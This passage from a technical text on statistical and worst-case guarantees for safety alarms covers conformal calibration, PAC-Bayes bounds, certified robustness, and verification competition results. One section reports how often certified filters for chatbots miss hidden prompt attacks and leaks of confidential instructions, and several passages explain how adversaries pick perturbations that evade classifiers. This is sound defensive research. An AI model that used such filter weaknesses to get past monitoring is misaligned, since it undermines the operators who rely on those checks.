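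A builder will want more than the minimum number of unsafe calibration cases, because a threshold set at the lowest score depends on a single case. If that case is strange or mislabelled, it could lower the threshold and cause many more false alarms. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that allows some misses. If n is at least (7.47/α) ln(1/δ), the alarm can miss nearly half the target share of the calibration cases. For a 5% target at 95% confidence, that means 448 unsafe cases, of which the alarm may miss 11. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 2,400 cases to allow the same share of misses. For a 1% target, the numbers are 2,238 and about 60,000.

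### Rules for choosing a threshold

Several methods in the literature turn these ideas into rules. They differ in which guarantee they give and in what they can adjust.

Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gives an average guarantee. It picks the highest threshold at which

(number of calibration cases missed + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next case as a miss. If the average over all n + 1 cases is at most α under that assumption, the true average is too. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its chance of being missed is also at most α. For misses, the rule gives the same threshold as conformal prediction, but it also works for losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that a scan-reading model fails to detect.

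Angelopoulos and colleagues tested that example on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 images for calibration and a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share of polyp pixels missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The average was just below the target, but many individual splits must have exceeded it. The rule also requires that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

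Risk-controlling prediction sets, introduced in 2021, have the same requirement but give a high-confidence guarantee. The builder calculates an upper confidence bound on the loss at each threshold, then picks the highest threshold where this bound and the bounds at all lower thresholds are within the target. When the loss is a miss, the builder can use the Clopper–Pearson bound.

Neyman–Pearson classification poses the problem as one of optimisation: among all classifiers with a miss rate of at most α, find the one with the fewest false alarms. The name comes from the theory of hypothesis tests, which likewise limits one kind of error before minimising the other. With a finite calibration set, the builder can meet the constraint at high confidence by the rule that Carlevaro and colleagues also use. A threshold that misses m of the n calibration cases is acceptable if

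Pr(at most m misses in n cases, when the miss rate is α) ≤ δ

With 199 unsafe cases and a 2% target, the average rule allows three misses, since (3 + 1)/200 is exactly 2%. The 95%-confidence rule allows none. An alarm with a 2% miss rate would catch all 199 cases only 1.8% of the time, but it would miss at most one of them 9.1% of the time, which exceeds the 5% that the rule permits. Allowing three misses leaves a 44% chance that the deployed alarm's miss rate is above 2%. Allowing none reduces the average miss rate to 0.5%, but the lower threshold will probably cause more false alarms.

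Learn-then-Test, also from 2021, drops the requirement that a more cautious setting never does worse. According to Jawad and colleagues, it treats each candidate setting as a separate hypothesis, tests whether that setting violates the target, and corrects for the number of tests. The candidates can be anything, including combinations of several thresholds or different wordings of an instruction. This flexibility requires more unsafe cases. With 20 candidates and the Bonferroni correction, establishing a 2% miss rate at 95% confidence takes 297 unsafe cases even for a candidate that catches them all, so 199 are not enough.

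Applying the same ranking to safe cases limits false alarms instead of misses. ConformalGuard, the phishing filter of Bista and colleagues, does this. Its guarantee doesn't limit misses, and at the stricter setting the filter let through twice as many phishing emails. Anyone comparing "conformal" alarms has to check whether each guarantee covers misses or false alarms.

Carlevaro and colleagues' own definition needs similar care. They look for a probabilistic safety region, a set of inputs that the classifier can declare safe with little risk. They start from classifiers with one adjustable parameter that shrinks or expands the region, and any classifier with a score can be put in this form by adding a constant to the score. The region has to satisfy

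Pr(the case is unsafe and lies in the region) ≤ ε

The paper describes this as the chance that a case is unsafe given that it lies in the region, but the formula gives the chance that a case is both unsafe and in the region. Neither is the miss rate. If 2% of all cases are unsafe and ε is 1%, a region can satisfy the formula while containing half of the unsafe cases. If fewer than 1% of cases are unsafe, a region that contains everything satisfies it. Dividing ε by the share of cases that are unsafe gives a limit on the miss rate. Builders can avoid this problem by applying the binomial rule above to the scores of unsafe cases alone.

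### Training an alarm to meet a bound

All of these rules take a trained classifier and adjust it afterwards. Farid and colleagues build the guarantee into the training. Their alarm watches a robot's camera images and predicts whether the robot is about to fail. It relies on PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a classifier picked at random from a probability distribution. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Here the distribution covers neural networks: each weight has a mean and a spread. The designers fix one distribution, the prior, before looking at the N training environments, and training produces another, the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

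true error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Memorising the training data moves the posterior a long way, so a low training error obtained by memorising doesn't produce a low bound. Because the inequality holds for every posterior at once, the designers can train on the same environments that they use for the bound, and they train by minimising its right-hand side.

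Farid and colleagues tried this on a drone that flies between obstacles and on a robot arm that picks up mugs. For the drone, they used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior and another 10,000 to optimise the bound. For the arm, they used 5,000 for each. They counted each whole flight as one case, so the similarity between successive camera images did not violate the independence assumption.

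| Task | Robot fails in | Bound on wrong predictions | Wrong predictions in new simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, scattered obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Arm, best control policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Arm, middling policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% |

Wrong predictions here include both misses and false alarms, so a predictor with a low total error rate can still be useless as an alarm. Farid and colleagues give an example in which 12.5% of cases are failures and the predictor with the fewest errors never warns, so it is wrong only 12.5% of the time but misses every failure. They therefore derived a further bound that weights the two errors separately and can limit the miss rate alone. In the drone simulations, the measured miss and false alarm rates stayed close to these bounds.

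They also flew a real drone 15 times in each setting. The alarm caught both failures in one setting and all nine in the other. Catching nine out of nine is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 28%. With a real robot arm and the middling policy, four of 30 predictions (13.3%) were wrong. That is slightly above the bound of 13.0%, but 30 trials are too few to show that the bound failed.

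Like Hoeffding's inequality, the PAC-Bayes bound contains a square root with 2N in the denominator, and it is similarly loose at low error rates. With 10,000 environments and δ at 5%, the added term is two percentage points even if training never moves away from the prior, so the method could not establish an error rate of 1%. A separate test would give a tighter result, which makes the PAC-Bayes bound more useful as a goal for training than as the final certificate. If the designers tried the finished drone alarm in 2,000 fresh environments and it was wrong in 10.1% of them, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be a little over 11%, compared with 12.8% from PAC-Bayes.

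### Alarms built from a few dozen failures

It may be impossible to write down what counts as dangerous, and there may be few failures. Feldman and colleagues built their alarm for a drone that uses a camera to steer through a gate. One of them watched 200 simulated flights and stopped the 45 that seemed about to miss the gate. The alarm compares the drone's current state with the states in those flights. The danger score rises as the distance to the nearest unsafe state shrinks relative to the distance to the nearest safe one.

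Calibration ordinarily requires keeping some of the unsafe flights out of training. Feldman and colleagues prove that an alarm of this type can use all of them for both training and calibration. They score each unsafe state against the other unsafe states and set the threshold from those scores. In an experiment with 25 unsafe flights, this allowed them to guarantee miss rates as low as 1/26, or 3.8%. A random forest classifier had to reserve ten of the 25 for calibration, so it could not guarantee a miss rate below 1/11, or 9.1%. It otherwise performed about as well, once it gave unsafe and safe examples equal weight.

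For the gate, they calibrated on 30 unsafe flights and 100 safe ones. Over 20 random divisions of the data, the average miss rate stayed within each target. In another simulation, the drone had to avoid obstacles unknown to its control system, and it crashed on 52% of flights. With an alarm calibrated on 25 crashes at a 20% target, all 50 new flights ended without a collision. About 26 of them would have crashed without the alarm, and the guarantee would have allowed about five of those crashes to happen without a warning.

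The guarantee holds for a whole flight, even though the alarm checks every moment of it. A flight counts as a miss only if the alarm stays silent throughout, so the miss rate for flights can't be higher than the miss rate for the final, unsafe moment. In a safe flight, however, each check is another chance for a false alarm, and the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms.

It also allows the warning to come at the moment the person would have stopped the flight. The flight-test monitor deals with this by calibrating on the aircraft's state a quarter of a second before it becomes unsafe. Feldman and colleagues calibrated that monitor ten times, each time on 50 unsafe simulated flights, and tested it on 500 others. The average miss rate was below the target across the range they tried. A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, separated safe from unsafe flights at least as well, but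 its average miss rate sometimes slightly exceeded the target.

They attribute the excess to averaging over only ten calibrations, which is plausible. With 50 unsafe cases and a 5% target, the miss rate varies between calibrations with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so an average of ten can easily be off by nearly a point. A pilot would fly with only one calibration and so would be exposed to the full 2.7-point standard deviation.

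### Filters without a threshold

Jawad and colleagues' chatbot filters produce no danger score to rank, and several commercial language models don't return the probabilities that could serve as one. The wordings of a filter's instructions also can't be ordered from lax to strict, since a rewording may stop some attacks and let in others. Jawad and colleagues therefore used Learn-then-Test for the simpler of their two methods, certified prompt search (CPS), which tests a fixed list of 20 wordings.

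One of their datasets, a small public collection of messages to chatbots, shows how much each requirement reduces the number of misses allowed. It had 149 attacks available for setting the guarantee. With a 10% target, an average guarantee for a filter with a threshold would allow 14 misses. A high-confidence guarantee at their δ of 10% would allow nine. With the correction for 20 wordings, CPS allowed five, or 3.4% of the attacks. It found no acceptable wording for either of the two language models they tried.

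CRISP, their version with limited feedback during the search, found one for both. Jawad and colleagues checked its guarantee by redrawing the data for the hidden-attack task 50 times and rerunning the whole search each time. CRISP returned a filter 49 times with a 20% target and all 50 times with a 30% target. All of these filters stayed within their targets on the test attacks, although the guarantee required this in only 90% of cases. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the targets. The 50 draws came from one pool of examples and overlapped, so they are weaker evidence than 50 separate datasets would be.

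They also tested filters for a chatbot's replies, with a target miss rate of at most 30%. In catching replies that revealed the chatbot's confidential instructions, CPS missed 21% of violations and let through 78% of harmless replies, while CRISP missed 8% and let through 60%. In catching replies that disclosed private information, CPS missed 15% and let through 97%, while CRISP missed 22% and let through 96%. All four filters met the target, but few operators would accept missing a fifth of violations.

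### Misses that come together

The same miss rate can produce misses that are spread out or clustered together. A fleet that meets 1,000 dangerous moments a year with a 5% miss rate will average 50 misses a year. If the misses are independent, the total will rarely go above 65. But if the classifier either catches or misses all the dangerous moments on a foggy day, the fleet may go months without a miss and then have dozens in one morning, with the same yearly average.

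Luo and colleagues accept this as a consequence of assuming only that each new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. Robots produce data in sequences, so successive cases resemble each other, and a guarantee that requires independence would not apply. Simultaneous failures matter less to a single driver than to a company with a large fleet. For a user who cannot accept them, Luo and colleagues suggest either the stronger guarantee or insurance, though insurance would only cover the company's losses, not prevent crashes.

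They also offer evidence that clustering is not a problem in practice. On the Lyft data, the variance of the miss rate over 100 random splits was below 0.003 at every target, which they call very low. But at the 4% target, the variance of 0.0019 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the target itself. Small test sets probably account for part of that spread. A more serious problem is that they took only one trajectory from each scene, which made the cases exchangeable but also removed the similar moments whose misses would be most likely to coincide.

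Misses can also cluster when the dangerous moments are independent, because every car in the fleet uses the same threshold. The alarm calibrated on 19 cases has a 5% chance of missing a given dangerous moment. It misses two particular ones only when they have the two lowest scores among the 21 cases, which has a probability of 1 in 210, or 0.48%. If misses were independent, the probability would be 0.25%. Once the alarm has missed one moment, the chance that it misses the next is 9.5%, since a miss is a sign that the threshold may be too high.

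A high-confidence guarantee limits the damage from a shared threshold because it bounds the miss rate of the one alarm that all the cars carry, but it does not address fog. To address fog, the company would have to calibrate on whole days or journeys and count each as a single case, as Farid and colleagues do with flights. It would then need 59 journeys that each contained a dangerous moment, rather than 59 dangerous moments, to show with 95% confidence that the alarm fails on no more than 5% of such journeys.

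## The case for worst-case certificates

The bounds so far apply to unsafe cases drawn from the operating distribution. However, some alarms face adversaries who search for unsafe cases the alarm will miss, and others are deployed before anyone knows what inputs they will receive. For these situations, defenders of worst-case certificates want a proof that covers every allowed change to a given input. Such a proof needs neither α nor δ because it does not estimate any frequency.

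### An opponent does not sample

Suppose a classifier reads a small colour image as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and its danger score is a weighted sum in which every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Each number may change by 2/255, or two brightness steps. If every number moves up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.004. An opponent who knows the weights can lower the numbers with positive weights and raise the others. Every change then reduces the score, which falls by 0.24 in total, about 55 times as far.

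If an unsafe image scores 0.1 above the threshold, random changes of this size will almost never cause a miss, but the opponent will choose a change that causes one on the first attempt. Testing on randomly altered images would give a miss rate close to zero. That rate is accurate for random changes but doesn't measure the risk from the opponent, whose chosen image would almost never appear in the test.

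The operating distribution may also be unknown when there is no attacker. A company that launches its driver-warning system in a new country has no recordings of dangerous moments there, and its existing probabilistic bound applies to traffic elsewhere. A worst-case certificate for an image depends on the classifier's computation and the allowed changes, so it stays valid however common or rare the image is.

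In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for people to notice could make an image-recognition network mislabel a photograph it had classified correctly. Researchers proposed defences, such as training on attacked images, but others often broke them with better attacks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, explain that a failed attack proves little because attack programs rely on heuristics and can miss an adversarial example that exists. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, describe the ideal result as the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of that change, and a certificate gives a lower bound, r.

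### A linear score

The simplest certificate is for a weighted sum. Suppose a classifier uses two features, a and b, and flags a case when the score 2a − b is positive. At a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score is 1.5. If each feature can change by at most r, an opponent can reduce the score most by lowering a by r, which subtracts 2r, and raising b by r, which subtracts another r. The score therefore falls by at most 3r. For any weighted sum, the largest possible drop is r times the sum of the absolute weights.

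With r = 0.4, the score falls by at most 1.2, so it stays at 0.3 or above and the flag is certified. With r = 0.6, the score can fall by 1.8, and the classifier fails to flag the altered input a = 0.4, b = 1.1, which scores −0.3. For a linear score, there is always either a proof that the flag holds or an attack that removes it. Here the certificate holds for every r below 0.5, and attacks succeed from 0.5 upward.

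### Through a ReLU layer

Neural networks are harder to certify because they alternate weighted sums with non-linear steps. The most common non-linear step is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For example, a network might have two neurons that both take a and b as inputs. One computes a − b and the other a + b, and each then applies a ReLU. The danger score is the second output minus the first, and the classifier flags scores of 0.1 or more. At a = 1 and b = 0.5, the outputs are 0.5 and 1.5, so the score is 1.0. Can changing each feature by up to 0.4 bring the score below 0.1?

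Interval bound propagation carries a lowest and a highest value through the network. Here a lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and b between 0.1 and 0.9. So a − b lies between −0.3 and 1.3, and the ReLU turns this range into 0 to 1.3. The sum a + b lies between 0.7 and 2.3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The score is therefore at least 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6. This is too low for a certificate, although it doesn't show that a miss is possible. The bound is loose because it is calculated with a = 0.6 in one neuron and a = 1.4 in the other.

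A linear relaxation avoids some of this looseness by keeping each neuron as a function of a and b. Write z for a − b. Between z = −0.3 and z = 1.3, the ReLU's output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends, which is 0.8125(z + 0.3). Subtracting this line from a + b gives

score ≥ 0.1875a + 1.8125b − 0.24375

The right-hand side is linear, so its minimum is easy to find. It is 0.05, at a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, still just short of the threshold.

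Branch and bound closes the gap by treating the two sides of the ReLU separately. If a − b is positive or zero, the first neuron outputs exactly a − b and the score is 2b, which is at least 0.2. If a − b is negative, the neuron outputs zero and the score is a + b, which is at least 0.7. Both lower bounds are above 0.1, so the flag is certified.

| Method | Score proven to be at least | Certified at a threshold of 0.1? |
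|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.6 | no |
| Linear relaxation | 0.05 | no |
| Linear relaxation with one split | 0.2 | yes |

CROWN (2018) and its successors apply linear relaxation to whole networks. Weng and colleagues explain that the classifier's margin, its score for the predicted class minus its score for another, lies between two linear functions of the input. A simple formula gives the minimum of the lower function over the allowed changes. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU, and α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to get the tightest final bound. β-CROWN adds the conditions that come from splitting, such as a ≥ b, to the linear bounds.

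### Exact solvers

Each ReLU that can switch between zero and a positive output may double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. Branch and bound reduces the work by splitting only where the current bound fails. If it runs for long enough, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, is also exact. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. It searches for an allowed input that violates the property, and splits a ReLU only when it has to.

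The underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Weng and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Reluplex could not scale to large realistic networks. Reluplex's original test was ACAS Xu, 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs. The original solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

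### Limiting how fast the score can change

Another approach is to build a network that is easy to certify. If moving the input a distance d never changes the score by more than K times d, then K is a Lipschitz constant of the score. A case that scores m above the threshold stays flagged under every change smaller than m/K. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version of this rule for classifiers with many classes. In the linear example above, m is 1.5, and K is 3 when distance means the largest change to any feature, so the radius is 1.5/3 = 0.5, the same as before.

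For a deep network, multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K, but it may be far too large to be useful. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a K of about a million. Designers therefore use layers that cannot stretch distances, such as those based on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input. The constant for the whole network is then at most 1. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on ten years of this work, certifying an input then takes no more computation than running the network on it once. The remaining problem is to train such a network to give large margins.

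### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with networks of any design. It turns the original classifier into a new "smoothed" classifier. To classify an input, one makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs the original classifier on them. The smoothed classifier flags the input if the original would flag more than half of all possible noisy copies.

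Let p be the probability that the original classifier flags a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps flagging under every change of length less than

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this result in 2019. Moving the input by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case, the flagged region ends at a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards it. The flagged share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d equals σΦ⁻¹(p).

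For example, with σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. In an image of 3,072 numbers, this radius allows a change of 82 brightness steps to one number, or about 1.5 steps to every number.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certifier samples noisy copies and uses the Clopper–Pearson method from the section on testing to compute a lower bound on p. If the original classifier flags all of 1,000 copies, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.25 is 0.62. If it flags all of 100,000 copies, the bound on p rises to 99.993% and the radius to 0.95.

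A smoothing certificate therefore covers every change within the radius, but it rests on sampling and can be wrong. If each certificate has 99.9% confidence, certifying 10,000 images may produce around ten false ones. The sampling is easier to trust than a sample of dangerous traffic, because the certifier generates the noise and can make the draws independent. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the operator has to classify many noisy copies of each image to make a decision, and that decision is an estimate too. More noise can extend the radius, but it also hides details that the classifier needs.

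### The 2026 competition

The verification competition gives every program the same problems and time limits on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers scale the points so that the best program on each set of problems gets 100. In 2026, α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

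The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed a change to a single pixel and others changes to all 150,528 numbers in the image. It did worse on two vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters each, which share their basic design with the language models behind chatbots. The test's designers had removed the transformer cases that were easy to prove or to attack, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200, with changes of up to 1/255. A large network can be easier to verify than a small one, because a small change to the input may leave most of its ReLUs on the same side of zero. Transformers contain several other kinds of non-linear step, and each needs its own bounds.

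A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 programs in the main track received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample, and the winner received one. Some mistakes may have gone unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, compared with the winner's 123, and earned full points because nobody produced a counterexample. The scoring does not establish whether ACT has better methods for transformers or a bug.

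Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a case very close to the threshold may be classified differently in use than in the proof. Ladner and colleagues say that the organisers eventually want each program to supply a proof with its verdict. A second, simpler program could then check the proof.

### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually summarise such proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. The table gives Ladner and colleagues' results for networks trained to be easy to certify. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet larger ones in 200. Each row covers 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

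| Images and network | Allowed change per number | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
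| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the share of test images that would withstand every allowed change. With unlimited time, the figure for the wide network at 2/255 could rise as high as 74.6%. The share of images that survive a standard set of attacks is an upper limit, so it can never be below the certified share. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both. The two limits can be close. In results collected in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), a network trained by a method called SABR had a certified accuracy of 62.6% at 2/255 and withstood attack on 65.8% of images.

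Ordinary training produces networks for which the bounds are too loose to prove much. Certified training therefore calculates bounds for each training image and penalises the network when they do not rule out a wrong answer. Kaulen and colleagues note that plain interval bounds currently give the best results for this, although they are among the loosest available. The newer methods combine them with attacks on the training images, and the balance between the two largely determines how much ordinary accuracy the network loses.

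Kaulen and colleagues tuned four such methods with the same budget and found that progress at 8/255 had stalled, with the original interval method still among the best. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that Lipschitz networks have led at that radius. Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, which is the same error as testing 20 versions of an alarm on one set of cases and reporting the best result. When they tuned on separate images, the results were worse in every comparison, so many published certified accuracies are probably too high.

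### A stable answer can be wrong

A certificate proves that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct, so a classifier that never flags anything can be certified everywhere. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but it can still be high for a classifier that misses every unsafe case. If 2% of the test cases are unsafe, a classifier that never flags anything has a certified accuracy of 98% at any radius. A buyer should ask what share of unsafe cases the classifier is certified to flag, and what its false alarm rate is.

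Stability may even be undesirable. In the flight-test example, a flight becomes unsafe when the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. A classifier that reads this acceleration directly should let 0.49 g pass and flag 0.51 g. A proof that its output stays the same within 0.02 g of 0.49 g would show that it misclassifies some flights. Certificates make sense only where the allowed changes don't affect the true answer, as when an image is brightened slightly.

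Since each certificate covers only one photograph, estimating the certified share among future photographs takes the same assumptions about sampling as any other test.

When a system has few inputs, however, a verifier can check whole regions at once. The ACAS Xu properties cover ranges of aircraft positions and speeds rather than small changes to one recorded encounter. The 2026 competition also included 12 control problems with two to six inputs, in which a network had to satisfy its safety conditions everywhere in a bounded range of states. Several programs settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. Each proof holds for any operating distribution within that range. An image, by contrast, has thousands of inputs, and most of the possible combinations look like noise, so it is hard to describe the region that contains all real photographs of dangerous traffic.

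### Time and computing power

Verification takes a lot of computing. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying CIFAR-10 networks from one training method at 2/255, and 1,585 hours on those from another. Much of this time was spent on a few difficult images. When they cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the totals fell to 208 and 227 hours, and the same networks still ranked best. A company that certifies a finished classifier once could spend this long, but 100 seconds per camera image is too slow for an alarm in a moving car.

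Lipschitz networks remove most of this burden because they give a certificate with every decision. Critics used to object that they worked only at small scale. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It reports certified accuracy up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models at a radius of 1. This answers the objection about scale, but only for networks designed to control their Lipschitz constant. A company that already has an ordinary network would have to replace it.

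Smoothing works with an existing network but multiplies the computation needed for each decision. Some of the best results on ImageNet also use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which makes them even slower. The method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) is nine to 12 times faster than these diffusion-based methods and, according to its developers, beats all other methods on ImageNet. Smoothing can even run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer the size of a credit card, which reached a certified accuracy of 85% on CIFAR-10 in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). That result covers changes whose absolute values add up to at most 0.5 over the whole image, a much smaller set than one that lets every number in the image move by 2/255.

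### The price in accuracy

Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with about 84% for the standard certified network at 2/255 and 57% at 8/255. A less accurate alarm misses more unsafe conditions, raises more false alarms, or both. These errors affect everyone, even if nobody ever attacks the system.

The defenders can reply that an ordinary network's accuracy helps little once an attack starts. Suppose an ordinary alarm misses 1% of unaltered unsafe cases and every attacked one, while a certified alarm misses 10% of unaltered cases and at most 30% of attacked ones. The certified alarm is sure to miss fewer cases overall if opponents attack more than about 11% of unsafe cases. Below that share, the ordinary alarm may well be the better choice. The share could easily be higher than 11% for a filter against weapons requests, since the people it has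 to stop have a reason to disguise their requests. For a driver warning, it is probably far lower.

Some of the loss in ordinary accuracy also comes from poor tuning. With better settings, Kaulen and colleagues raised the ordinary accuracy of one older method by nearly six percentage points over the best published results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They still found that, among the best settings, higher certified accuracy came with lower ordinary accuracy. At 8/255 the loss is so large that few builders of alarms would accept it.

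### Which changes to allow

Critics also say that the usual perturbation sets don't resemble real changes to images. Fog changes most pixels by far more than two steps of brightness, and an opponent who can put a sticker on a road sign has no reason to keep to small changes. A certificate may not carry over from one mathematical set to another either. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers* describes a Lipschitz network, BRONet, that had a certified accuracy of 42.5% for changes of length up to 108/255. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that length allows just under two steps per color value. Attacks allowed two steps per color value failed on 68.8% of images, so the network was probably much more robust to such changes than its certificate could show.

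Engineers can choose other sets of inputs to verify. One group of problems in the 2026 competition concerned networks that recognise objects in a room while the camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples to six, but the movements were only about 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. The verifier also let each pixel vary independently within its own range, so the set included images that no camera movement would produce. A proof therefore covers more images than necessary, but a counterexample may be an image the camera would never produce. In another group, a second network generated sheared versions of handwritten digits, and several programs settled all 72 cases, 64 of them with proofs.

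Verifying a text classifier takes an extra step, because a sentence has no pixel values to adjust. In the competition's safeNLP problems, some sentences asked a chatbot whether it was human, and others asked for medical advice. The designers wrote or generated variants of a sentence, converted each variant into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained them all. The task was to prove or disprove that a small classifier gave the same answer throughout each box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662, even though the designers had trained the classifiers against attacks within such boxes.

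A proof for one of these boxes covers every variant the designers thought of, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also leaves out the language model that converts sentences into numbers. That model is far larger than the classifier, and an opponent can choose the wording of its input.

Weng and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that worst-case analysis is too cautious when engineers know the distribution of a sensor's noise. They instead calculate the probability that this noise changes the classifier's answer. This suits a camera with electronic noise, but it gives up the protection against someone who deliberately alters the input.

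## Guarantees that combine probability and perturbation

Engineers can combine worst-case analysis with probability in two ways. They can measure how often the worst-case change to an input causes a miss. Or they can allow a small fraction of the changes to an input to alter the output, as Weng and colleagues do for random noise.

### Counting worst cases

Certified accuracy is the share of test images whose correct answers a verifier can certify. If the test images are a random sample, the Clopper–Pearson method bounds this share just as it bounds a miss rate.

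For an alarm, the quantity of interest is the robust miss rate, the probability that at least one allowed change makes the classifier miss an unsafe case from the operating distribution. Leaving the case unaltered counts as an allowed change, so every ordinary miss is also a robust miss. And if some allowed change causes a miss, no valid certificate can exist for that case. Therefore

miss rate ≤ robust miss rate ≤ share of unsafe cases not certified as flagged

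Suppose a classifier flags all 300 unsafe cases in a test, and a verifier certifies 240 of those flags. Counting the other 60 as misses gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 24.2% on the robust miss rate, at 95% confidence. The same test gives an upper bound of 1% on the ordinary miss rate. Some of the 60 uncertified cases may withstand every allowed change but lack a proof. If attacks succeed on 30 of them, the robust miss rate is also at least about 7%, again at 95% confidence.

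If the certificates come from randomized smoothing, a few may be wrong. At 99.9% confidence per certificate, allowing for these errors raises the bound by less than 0.1 percentage points.

A larger test would bring the 24% closer to 20% but no lower, because the verifier would still fail on about a fifth of the cases. The standard CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition had a certified accuracy of 66% at 2/255. An alarm with certificates for 66% of unsafe cases could never get a bound below 34%, however many cases its builder tested. To lower the bound further, the builder needs tighter proofs, a more robust classifier or a lower threshold.

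### Calibrating on the lowest scores

Robust conformal prediction determines how far to lower the threshold. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains that the ordinary conformal guarantee fails for an attacked case because that case is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases.

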